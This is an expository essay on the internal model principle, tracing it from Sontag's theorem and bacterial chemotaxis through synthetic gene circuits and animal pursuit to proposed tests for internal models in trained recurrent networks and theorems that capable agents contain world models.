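Francis and Wonham's theorem is awkward to apply to a cell. It assumes that the system is already divided into a plant and a controller. Its robustness condition would also require a bacterium to adapt perfectly even if attractants had arbitrary direct connections to the motor signals, which is hard to check in an experiment. In 2003, Sontag proved a version that needs neither the division nor the robustness condition, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*.

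He replaces robustness with *signal detection*, which means that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output. Formally, if we differentiate the output y repeatedly, the input u eventually appears, and the first time it does, it is multiplied by something that is never zero. In the sunny room this happens at the first derivative, because the sunshine d appears directly in dx/dt. The perfectly insulated room fails the condition because its temperature never responds to the weather. An engineer would usually want such a room, just as they would want cruise control to hold a car's speed steady on hills, but a bacterium that never responded to attractant couldn't find food.

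The theorem concerns systems with one input, which enters the equations linearly, and one output. Its other conditions are:

1. For every input in the class, and from every starting state, the system's state stays bounded and the output tends to zero.
2. The exosystem keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting state. Constants and steady oscillations qualify, but a signal that grows forever does not.
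3. Two technical conditions guarantee a suitable change of variables. Linear systems always satisfy them, but Sontag calls them "quite strong" for nonlinear ones.

The system can therefore be rewritten in two parts. One part receives only the output y as its input, and when y is zero, it can generate every signal in the class.

The proof relies mainly on the system having a trajectory along which y is always zero. Every derivative of y is then zero too, including the first one that contains u. Setting that derivative to zero gives an equation for u in terms of the internal state. In the sunny room with its integral controller, the equation is 0 = −x − z + d. Since x = 0, the disturbance d equals z.

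Sontag illustrates the theorem with a published model of chemotaxis in which the total concentration of receptors changes at a rate equal to the output, and is therefore an integrator. He says there is no point in applying the theorem to this model, because anyone with the equations can find the integrator directly. The theorem is more useful for choosing between models, because if a cell meets the conditions, biologists can reject any proposed mechanism that lacks an internal model.

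### Can a feedforward circuit do the same job?

Some circuits adapt perfectly without measuring their output, which is the main objection to inferring feedback from adaptation. In an *incoherent feedforward loop*, the signal affects the output by two opposing routes. The review *Systems Biology* describes one in which a signal raises the level of a protein X. X increases the production of both Y and the output Z, and Y speeds up the removal of Z. When the signal doubles, the production of Z doubles, and eventually the removal rate per molecule of Z doubles too. Z therefore returns to its old level, although nothing in the circuit responds to Z.

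A linear example makes it easier to see how this fits with Sontag's theorem. Let

dx/dt = d − m − x and dm/dt = d − m,

where x is the output and m is a slow copy of the signal d. Once m has caught up with d, the two cancel and x returns to zero. The output never affects m. But if we define z = m − x, the two equations give

dz/dt = x.

The quantity z adds up the output over time, as an integral controller would. The system meets all of Sontag's conditions and the theorem holds for it, but the circuit has no feedback connection. The internal model is a difference between two quantities, not a component that receives the output. *Systems Biology* says only that the nature of the integral control may not be readily apparent.

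Changing the parameters reveals that this circuit is feedforward. If the second route weakens to 95%, so that dx/dt = d − 0.95m − x, the output settles at 0.05d, the same error that the feedforward controller made in the sunny room. The circuit with X, Y and Z is harder to identify this way, because the final level of Z depends on the reaction rates but not on the signal. Changing a rate gives Z a new resting level, but the circuit still adapts. The cells that Alon and colleagues studied behaved in the same way when the amount of CheR changed. Those results ruled out fine-tuning but not, on their own, every feedforward circuit. The argument for feedback in chemotaxis also relies on chemistry, because active receptors switch on CheB, which then removes tags faster.

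The shape of the response may not settle the question either. Some sensory systems show *fold-change detection*, in which the whole course of the response depends only on the ratio of the new signal to the old one. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* derives this property for a bacterium whose circuit has integral feedback, but notes that incoherent feedforward loops can have it too.

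A better test is to disturb the output directly while leaving the signal alone. In the linear example, a constant disturbance e added to dx/dt leaves the output permanently at e, since nothing corrects it. Integral feedback would bring the output back to zero. If researchers can also cut the connection from the output to the supposed controller, doing so should stop the correction.

### Building a controller inside a cell

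Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, did both with a circuit that they built themselves and put into *E. coli*. It uses two proteins that disable each other in pairs. The cell makes the first at a constant rate μ and the second at a rate θx, proportional to the output x. The first protein increases the output. If z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of the two proteins and η sets how fast they pair up, then

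dz₁/dt = μ − ηz₁z₂ and dz₂/dt = θx − ηz₁z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the pairing term:

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx.

The difference between the two amounts is therefore an integrator, although neither amount is one by itself. If the system settles, it settles at x = μ/θ.

To disturb the output, Aoki and colleagues switched on an enzyme that destroys the regulated protein. Fluorescence, their measure of the output, hardly changed in the complete circuit but fell by more than 40% under most conditions in a version without the feedback. In a second experiment, the circuit controlled how fast the cells grew. When the temperature dropped from 37°C to 30°C, cells with feedback kept growing at about the same rate, while those without feedback slowed down significantly.

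The circuit adapted fully only over about a threefold range of output levels. Growing cells also dilute both proteins, so the integrator leaks, although simulations suggested that the resulting error could be small.

Aoki and colleagues also proved a theorem about which controllers can work inside noisy cells. They allow the controlled network to be arbitrary and require the average output to return to its target for any values of the other reaction rates. Every controller that does this must contain the same arrangement of two opposing groups of molecules that cancel each other. Without noise, other designs work too. The result considerably extends Wonham's abstract theorem, which doesn't allow for randomness, but it covers only the average over many cells, or over a long time in one cell. The feedback circuit tended to make individual cells more variable.

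The principle did more to guide research here than in chemotaxis. *A cybergenetic framework for engineering intein-mediated integral feedback control systems* names it as the motivation for the two-protein design. Agrawal, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation in a synthetic biomolecular integral controller*, tested another synthetic integral controller outside living cells. These engineers knew they needed an integrator and had to work out which molecules could act as one. Someone analysing an unfamiliar network instead starts with the molecules and has to work out whether any of them act as an integrator.

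### Arms in a force field

Neuroscientists also look for internal models, but *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes a significant gap between their use of the term and that of control theorists. In neuroscience, an internal model is often a *forward model*, which predicts the result of a movement before the senses report it. One reason to expect such models is that signals from the eyes and muscles arrive late. *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* (2009) makes a stronger claim in its title. A forward model of an arm is a model of the plant, which the internal model principle doesn't require.

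The best-known evidence comes from people reaching for targets while holding the handle of a robot. In an experiment that Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi published in 1994, the robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. At first the force bent the movements, but with practice they became nearly straight again. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, the movements bent the opposite way, an error called an *after-effect*.

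The after-effect, an error in the opposite direction once the push had gone, shows that the nervous system had learned to produce a compensating force and went on producing it. If people had resisted the push only by stiffening their arms, much as a proportional controller with a high gain reduces any error, their arms would have moved straight after the push stopped.

The integral controller in the sunny room also has an after-effect. If the sun suddenly goes behind a cloud, the stored command is still −1, and the room's temperature falls about 0.55 degrees below its target before it recovers. A controller that reads a sunlight sensor stops cooling at once, and the room stays on target. Bacteria behave like the integral controller in this respect. Adding attractant makes them tumble less for a while, and removing it makes them tumble more.

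However, an after-effect doesn't show that the stored compensation depends on feedback, because the linear feedforward example above also produces one. There, m is still at its old value when the signal stops, so the output swings below zero. The force field also fits the theorem poorly. The force depends on how the hand moves, so the person can influence it, and the robot is therefore not an exosystem. The force field is closer to a change in the plant, and people learn how the force depends on their own movement.

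### Chasing prey

Dragonflies have to deal with a disturbance they don't control, the path of a flying insect. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that they catch 83% to 97% of the prey they pursue. They fly towards where the prey is going to be. Matteo Mischiati and colleagues tracked the heads and bodies of dragonflies in flight and reported in 2015 that the head turns predictively to keep the prey in view. They concluded that most of the steering relies on models of the dragonfly's own body and of the prey's motion, while vision responds to unexpected turns.

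Successful interception is not enough to establish this. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the hunting flights of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions and found that a simple rule, proportional navigation, accounted for both. The pursuer turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to its target is changing. This often leads it to a meeting point ahead of the target, although it never calculates where that point is.

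*Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* describes human chases in which pursuers sometimes changed direction before they could have seen their opponent turn, and sometimes when the opponent didn't turn at all. The mistaken changes may be more revealing than the correct ones, because a purely reactive rule can't produce a response to a turn that never happened. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* supports the idea that hunting fish make separate forecasts of the target's motion and their own.

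What a dragonfly regulates is also less clear than what a bacterium regulates. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that hundreds of recorded captures fit several steering strategies about equally well. The dragonfly may hold the prey's position on its retina constant, or it may line up its body with the prey's path and keep the prey within a cone overhead. Chemotaxis researchers could measure the tumbling frequency, choose the dose of attractant and change the amount of one protein at a time, so they knew which quantity to explain and could see which changes left it steady. If they had chosen the wrong regulated variable, they could have found a close correlation between some internal signal and the outside world and still misidentified the controller.

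## How would the test be run on a trained network?

A trained network is much easier to experiment on than a dragonfly, because a researcher can rerun the same episode exactly and change one part of the network while leaving the rest alone. This access lets a researcher turn the conditions of the linear theorem into a seven-step test. The steps are derived from the theorem and are not an established method, and no published study appears to have carried out all of them.

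1. Propose a regulated variable, a quantity that the network seems to keep on target. The control theorist William Powers devised a way to check such proposals.
2. Apply a disturbance with a known generator. The network must not see the disturbance directly, or it could cancel it by feedforward.
3. Change the plant slightly, leave the network's weights alone, and check whether the error still vanishes.
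4. Look for internal activity that reproduces the generator.
5. Hold the error input at zero and check whether this activity continues.
6. Remove the activity and check whether regulation fails for this disturbance but not for others.
7. Switch off the disturbance and look for an after-effect, like the bent movements people make when a robot stops pushing their arm.

Holding the error input at zero most directly tests the theorem's conclusion that the controller can generate the cancelling command without any input. Bin and colleagues show that a nonlinear controller must also be able to do this if it measures only the error and brings it to zero.

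### A disturbance that repeats every 20 steps

Suppose that a small recurrent network controls a room. A *recurrent* network has hidden units whose values carry over from one time step to the next, which gives it a memory. The room's error follows

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t + d_t,

where the disturbance d_t = sin(2πt/20) repeats every 20 steps. The network sees only x. Two hidden units, a and b, are enough to regulate the room:

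a_{t+1} = 1.902a_t + b_t + 0.515x_t

b_{t+1} = −a_t − 0.527x_t

u_t = −a_t − 0.902x_t

An engineer could choose these weights by hand. Training would probably produce something messier, but the same analysis applies.

When x is zero, the eigenvalues of the hidden units' update satisfy λ² − 1.902λ + 1 = 0, which gives 0.951 ± 0.309i. Both have magnitude 1, so the oscillation neither grows nor fades. Their angles are ±18 degrees, a twentieth of a full turn, so the oscillation repeats every 20 steps. For a disturbance of period T, the eigenvalues should be e^(±2πi/T).

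Most recurrent networks are nonlinear, with an update such as h_{t+1} = φ(Wh_t + mx_{t+1}), where φ is a squashing function. The researcher sets x to zero, finds a resting state and multiplies each row of W by the slope of φ at that unit. The resulting matrix should have eigenvalues near 0.951 ± 0.309i. If the oscillation is large enough to saturate the units, this approximation is no longer accurate, and the researcher must follow the activity for 20 steps to see whether it returns to where it started.

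The test requires the eigenvalues of the network alone. In the example, the network and the room together have three eigenvalues, all equal to 0.5. These eigenvalues show that the loop is stable, but not that it contains an oscillator.

To remove the oscillator, the researcher deletes *a* from the command, which leaves u_t = −0.902x_t. The table gives the amplitude of the final error for disturbances of size 1.

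| Disturbance | No controller | Whole network | Oscillator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.00 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Period 40 | 1.95 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Period 21 | 1.84 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Period 20 | 1.83 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Period 10 | 1.51 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Removing the oscillator ruins regulation at or very near period 20. It makes a moderate difference at period 40 and slightly improves regulation against constant disturbances and those of period 10.

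The network passes the other steps too. If the actuator weakens to 95%, the error still goes to zero. If the researcher holds x at zero, a keeps oscillating. If the disturbance stops at its peak, the temperature drops one degree below target at the next time step and takes about nine steps to return to within a tenth of a degree.

Training can produce eigenvalues of this kind. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) found that when networks learn to add up their input, one eigenvalue of the recurrent weights separates from the rest. Networks that learn to imitate a damped oscillation acquire a separate pair. Both kinds of network learned these operations directly, though, and not as a by-product of regulating something.

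A matching eigenvalue can also be a coincidence. In a network of 100 units with random weights, scaled so that the eigenvalues fill the circle of radius 1, most points inside the circle are roughly 0.1 from an eigenvalue. A match to within 0.1 is therefore weak evidence, but a match to within 0.01 would be hard to explain by chance.

### Controls

A network with a high gain can keep the error small without an internal model, but its error is about equally small at neighbouring periods. An oscillator produces a sharp dip in the error at its own period, as the table shows. Measurement noise also helps to distinguish the two, because a high-gain controller can make the error as small as its designer likes but amplifies the noise (Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, 2021, *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*).

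The network may instead have memorised a schedule of commands, because the disturbance started the same way in every training episode. A schedule would continue with the error input at zero, so it would pass step 5. The researcher can rule this out by varying the size and starting point of the disturbance. An internal model adjusts to both, and when its input stops, its output continues at whatever size it had reached. A fixed schedule also fails when the plant changes. In the example, it would leave an error of about 0.09 with the actuator at 95%.

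Clocks are harder to rule out. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that the hidden states of recurrent policies settle into closed loops once the agent and its environment repeat the same pattern of behaviour, so periodic activity during normal operation may depend on the environment. Activity that continues without the error input could still be a clock that the network uses for something else. In that case, removing it should not affect regulation.

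A clock can also be one part of an internal model. Suppose the network receives the time as an input and sends the command

u_t = −p sin(2πt/20) − q cos(2πt/20),

using the error only to adjust p and q. At zero error, p and q stay constant, so both eigenvalues of the network's memory are 1, and the clock supplies the oscillation. A researcher who looked only for 0.951 ± 0.309i would wrongly conclude that the network had no internal model.

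Finally, a flexible probe could reconstruct the disturbance from traces of past errors in the network's activity, even if the network never does so. Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted mapping can make even a random network appear to implement a given algorithm. A linear probe is safer. The researcher should also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights that receives the same inputs, and on a network that learned to counter a different period. An even better check is to train the probe during normal operation and then hold the error input at zero. If the probe's estimate keeps matching the real disturbance, the network must be keeping track of it.

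### The nearest experiments

Two studies ran experiments similar to parts of this test. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units to make a cursor follow a moving target. The target's path combined four oscillations with periods between 2.5 and 10 seconds. The networks learned to follow the slowest oscillation first and the fastest last. Each time they learned to follow another oscillation, the tracking error dropped and the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights changed.

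These changes are consistent with an internal model, but the networks received the target's position as well as the cursor's, so they could have used the target directly, as a feedforward controller does. Ger and Barak wanted to explain how networks learn, so they did not change the plant or hold the error at zero during the tracking task.

Ger and Barak's set-up allows an exact prediction. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the network keeps 90% of its old state and adds a tenth of what the recurrent weights W produce. To sustain the slowest oscillation by itself, W would need eigenvalues near 0.980 ± 0.628i. Their code is published, so other researchers could test the prediction.

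In the other study, the network did not receive the disturbance as an input. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, analysed a network trained by reward (*reinforcement learning*) to hold an underwater platform in place against forces made up of several oscillations. They reduced the network's hidden states to a small set of key states and found that in about 70% of test episodes the network cycled through some of them in step with the disturbance.

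However, the forces were often too strong for the thrusters to counter, so no controller could have brought the error to zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. The network observed the platform's position and velocity throughout, so the platform's own motion may have driven the cycles. Holding those inputs steady would have shown whether the cycles continued.

A third case shows why changing the plant matters. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a flight controller for small aircraft that learned in a simulator to use integral action against disturbances. In real flights, a steady error remained. The researchers tried an integrator without a leak, different rewards and training with added disturbances, but none of these removed the error entirely. Testing this controller only in the simulator would have led a researcher to overestimate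 its robustness.

### Networks that are only nearly on target

*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) distinguishes three standards of regulation. In *asymptotic* regulation, the error goes to zero. In *approximate* regulation, it ends up below some bound, and in *practical* regulation, the designer can make that bound as small as needed by tuning the controller. The theorem covers only asymptotic regulation, which trained networks rarely achieve.

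A small error does not imply an internal model, as the proportional controller with a gain of 99 showed in the sunny room. A higher gain can always reduce the error further in that room, so there is no general threshold below which the error proves that a model is present.

For some plants, though, a researcher can work out the smallest error that gain alone could achieve. In the room with the 20-step disturbance, a proportional gain of 1.5 or more makes the loop unstable, because the controller acts only once per step and overcorrects. Proportional gain alone therefore can't reduce the error below about 0.51. A linear network with an error of 0.04 in that room would have to be using its memory.

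Leaks blur the distinction between gain and memory. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) analyses a controller that steers a language model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. The controller combines a proportional response, with gain κ_p, and a leaky integral of past errors, with gain κ_i. The final error is

e = N / (1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i)),

where N, φ and g depend on the model and the controller's fixed settings. Since the formula contains only the sum of the two gains, the leaky integral reduces a constant error exactly as much as the same amount of extra proportional gain would. The final error therefore can't reveal whether the controller has a memory.

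Approximate regulation allows a graded version of the test. If the eigenvalues in the example shrink to 0.99 times their proper size, the oscillation loses 18% of its strength every 20 steps when the error input is zero. With the error input connected, the final error is about 0.04. If they shrink only to 0.999 times their proper size, the final error is about 0.004. An oscillator with a period of 21 steps instead of 20 leaves an error of about 0.06. In each case the error is roughly four times the distance between the network's eigenvalue and the correct value, 0.951 + 0.309i. The factor would differ in another network, but the researcher could calculate it from the weights and compare the predicted error with the measured error. A match would be much better evidence than an eigenvalue in approximately the right place.

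Noise keeps a controller from being autonomous, but it is less of a problem for the test than for the general theorem. In a linear loop, the effects of the noise and the disturbance add up, so a researcher can recover the noise-free error by averaging many runs with the same disturbance. Step 5 still works because it removes the noise along with the rest of the input.

Averaging does not help if the disturbance itself is random. When the disturbance's size and timing drift, an old estimate of them gradually becomes useless, so a network can perform better by letting its internal oscillation fade. The corresponding eigenvalues would then lie inside the circle of radius 1. The network would have a useful model of the disturbance but would fail a test that required the oscillation to continue forever.

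*Regulation without calibration* questions whether exactness is the right standard. A generator that runs on its own can't correct errors in its timing, and if its parameters are slightly wrong, it drifts away from the signal it should reproduce. The article proposes regulating discrete events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes its lowest point, instead of the whole trajectory. *Event disturbance rejection* (2025) describes simulations of a spiking system in which mismatched parameters left a continuous error but did not change the pattern of spikes. This standard might suit networks that choose between discrete actions, but there is no theory of event regulation yet, so there is no theorem for inferring an internal model from it.

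### Nonlinear plants and networks

In nonlinear regulation theory, for the error to stay at zero, there must be a plant state x(w) and a command u(w) for each exosystem state w that together hold the plant on target. Bin and colleagues recount that Alberto Isidori and Christopher Byrnes gave the general formulation in 1990 and linked it to a set of conditions now called the *regulator equations*. Isidori and Byrnes's design needed an accurate model of the plant. Jie Huang and Ching-Fang Lin then recognised that a robust controller must reproduce the solution of these equations, which is generally a nonlinear function of the disturbance.

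A researcher testing a network should therefore look for a generator of the command that cancels the disturbance, since that command can contain frequencies that the disturbance lacks. Suppose the disturbance enters the room as d + 0.1d² instead of d. Squaring a sine wave gives a constant plus an oscillation at twice the frequency, so the extra term adds a constant push of 0.05 and an oscillation of size 0.05 with a period of 10 steps. The two-unit network still removes the error at period 20, but by the figures in the table, it leaves a constant error of about 0.04 and an oscillating error of about 0.05. To remove these too, it would need an eigenvalue of 1 and another pair at 0.809 ± 0.588i.

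Engineers deal with this by adding oscillators. *Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems* (2024) uses an integrator together with oscillators at several multiples of the basic frequency. For one class of nonlinear plants, Astolfi and colleagues proved that each oscillator removes its own frequency from the error and that the remaining error shrinks as more oscillators are added, though removing it completely takes infinitely many.

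Bin, Astolfi and Marconi generalised the first part of this result. If the loop stays stable and the internal model settles into an oscillation with the expected period, the error contains none of the frequencies built into the model, even after small nonlinear changes to the plant.

They also proved that exact robust regulation is sometimes impossible. Their example is the simple plant dx/dt = w + u, where w is a sine wave of known frequency. Arbitrarily small nonlinear changes in how w enters the plant can add any small combination of N multiples of that frequency. Describing such a combination takes 2N + 1 numbers, so a smooth controller that can cancel all of them needs more internal variables as N grows. Since N has no upper limit, no smooth controller with a finite number of internal variables can cancel every combination. A trained network with smooth units is such a controller, so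 a researcher can't require it to withstand every small change of this kind. The test should instead check whether particular frequencies disappear from the error.

These results show that a controller with the right oscillators will remove certain frequencies, but the test needs the reverse inference, from regulation to a model. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi describe fully extending the linear principle to nonlinear systems as an open problem. The reverse inference can fail if some error remains. For example, a nonlinear network could multiply leftover errors that repeat 2 and 3 times every 20 steps, producing an oscillation that repeats once every 20 steps. The network could then use this oscillation to cancel a 20-step disturbance without storing an oscillator for it. Holding the error input at zero would reveal this, because the oscillation would stop.

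He and Huang (2026), in *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection*, note that existing methods work only when the solution of the regulator equations has a special form, such as a polynomial in the disturbance. For sinusoidal disturbances, they propose a method that starts from a standard internal model instead. Training will not necessarily produce either kind of design.

### Networks without memory

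A network that receives only the current error and has no memory can't contain an oscillator. It sends the same command whenever the error is zero. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) addresses a similar limitation in reinforcement learning, where policies often choose an action from the current state alone and a strong disturbance can leave a steady error. The paper proposes adding a state that imitates an integrating feedback loop.

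Many current networks, including most language models, keep no hidden state of the kind described above but read a *context window*, a record of recent inputs and outputs. Such a record can serve as the memory. The command of the two-unit network can be rewritten using only past commands and errors:

u_t = 1.902u_{t−1} − u_{t−2} − 0.902x_t + 1.201x_{t−1} − 0.375x_{t−2}.

A network without recurrent units could compute this from a window of three steps. At zero error, the formula reduces to u_t = 1.902u_{t−1} − u_{t−2}, which generates a sine wave with a period of 20 steps. The eigenvalues are still 0.951 ± 0.309i, but they belong to the loop that feeds the network's earlier commands back to it, and no weight matrix inside the network needs to have them. To run step 5 on such a network, the researcher has to replace the errors in the window with zeros while still adding the network's new commands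 to the window as usual.

A short window that contains only errors is not enough, because once the error has been zero for the length of the window, nothing in it depends on the disturbance. A window that reaches back to the start of the episode would work in principle, because the network could recompute all its earlier commands from it.

The memory can also be part of the environment. If a heating valve stays where the network last put it, and the network only turns it a little further open or closed in response to the error, the valve's position adds up past errors. The room then has integral control, although the network itself has no memory and therefore no integrator. A researcher would find the internal model only by counting the valve as part of the controller.

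## Does competence at many goals require a world model?

The internal model principle concerns a controller with a single goal and guarantees only a model of the disturbance. Since 2024, several researchers have proved theorems about agents that can do many different things. These theorems replace perfect regulation with a limit on *regret*, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. They show that the agent's behaviour contains a model of what its own actions do.

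The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent does not need an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model and the agent can simply react to what it senses.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changed environments must have learned a causal model, including which variables influence which. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead.

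### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses from a finite set of at least two actions. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent always sees the current state. It receives a goal, and the goal and the history so far fully determine each action.

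The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these subgoals, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals. A composite goal offers a choice between sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, finding the engineer is the better choice. The robot's choice therefore gives information about how likely each option is to succeed, and the proof uses this information.

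An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of every P with a known limit on the error. A record of the current state, such as where the pieces stand on a chessboard, doesn't count. They prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

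|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, the failure rate is 0.1 and the depth is 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same error bound at depth 451.

For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.001, the agent with failure rate 0.1 and depth 51 could have an error of nearly 0.007, so it might act as if the event never happens.

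### Extracting the model

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.3. A researcher who wants to recover this number from the robot's policy can give it the following choice:

- Take action A now, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times.
- Take action B now, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier option. Its first action reveals which one it picked, so the researcher can stop there and ask again with a different k.

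| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

An optimal robot switches to "at most k" at k = 3. The extraction algorithm subtracts 0.5 from this k and divides by the 10 attempts, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25.

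Ten presses are too few for a precise estimate, because the robot would make the same choices for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.355. The estimate of 0.25 falls slightly outside this range. The proof of the error bound leaves out the subtraction, and without it the estimate here would be exactly 0.3. With 100 presses, the switch comes at k = 30 and the algorithm returns 0.295.

This also works if the robot isn't optimal. Picking the wrong option at k = 2 would cut its chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38, a loss of 38%, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must make the same choices as an optimal one. A less competent robot might switch too early or too late, but only where the two options' chances of success are not too far apart.

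Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model. The same algorithm works for any agent and environment that meet the assumptions, and it needs no access to the network's weights or activity. Although the theorem assumes competence at every composite goal up to depth n, its proof uses only a small set of either-or goals. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because it has one subgoal for the first action and two for each attempt.

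### Agents that care only about the next step

The algorithm relies on goals with several steps, and Richens and colleagues prove that it has to. If an agent is only guaranteed to be optimal for goals that must be met at the next step, no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of P from its policy.

An agent of this kind only has to know which action is most likely to reach the desired states. If the robot has two buttons that work equally well, pressing either one is optimal, whether each opens the door once in 100 presses or 99 times. If one button works better, the robot's choice shows which one, but not how often either opens the door. The robot might know these probabilities anyway, but it doesn't need to know them to be competent.

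### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then used a simpler algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a series of successes and a series of failures.

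| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still fairly accurate. Their average error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

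However, each agent already contained an explicit model, learned from its experience, and chose between options by comparing probabilities in that model. The algorithm recovered the model from the agent's choices alone. This is a good test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show that an agent built without a model would acquire one. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error hardly changed beyond depth 100. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes about the environment, which more questions would not remove.

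### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two options would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the limit on the error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

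Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. The goals in the original proof combine many alternatives, since three openings in ten presses can happen in 120 orders. The simpler goals have only two, like those in the experiments. For example, the robot could choose between the door opening on the first press and staying shut for the first k presses. The chance of staying shut is 0.7 for one press, 0.49 for two, 0.34 for three and 0.24 for four. An optimal robot therefore starts to prefer the opening at k = 4, which puts P between about 0.276 and 0.318. This range is narrower than the one from the ten-press goals, and the simpler goals have a depth of at most nine.

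The theorem holds even for an agent that can't see which state it is in, because only its first choice requires competence. The either-or goals have no deadline, so after its first action a blind robot can move and act at random. It will eventually have pressed the button ten times, even though it can't tell when it is at the button.

Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes. For instance, in an environment where every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities. Penalising the agent for taking a long time might also make the result false.

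### Betting on observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average, so the agent may fail badly at a few goals. The estimator adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" for each k, subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts. For the optimal robot and ten presses, the sum is 3 and the estimate is again 0.25. The disadvantage is that part of the error limit is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows. An agent could do well overall and still be quite wrong about a few transitions.

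When the agent can't see the full state, Nayebi replaces goals about true states with bets on future observations. The agent receives a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, and bets on whether the observations will be in that set. An agent with low average regret must usually pick the more likely side when the odds aren't close to even.

Such bets don't reveal the exact probabilities. Suppose a hidden switch is on with probability 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another, and any action reveals its position. The best bets are the same in both buildings. To tell the buildings apart, a researcher can let the agent choose between betting that the switch is on and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries, at odds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers betting on the switch to six of them in the first building and to nine in the second. Wentworth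 did something similar in his version of the good regulator theorem by varying the cost of protecting pipes from frost.

Nayebi then proves that low regret requires a memory that distinguishes any two histories that often call for confident and opposite bets. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees, and the agent has to bet on whether the next reading will be higher. The probability that it will be higher is 0.9 if the room has been warming up and 0.1 if it has been cooling down. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, so its regret averages at least 0.44 over the two.

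This constrains the agent's internal state as well as its behaviour, but the constraint is easy to satisfy. A network that keeps a complete record of its observations, as a language model may do in its context window, satisfies it because the record is different for every history. Nayebi says more about the form of the memory by also assuming that it makes only the distinctions the bets require. If two such agents have regret close to zero on the same bets, their memories must match except for how the states are labelled.

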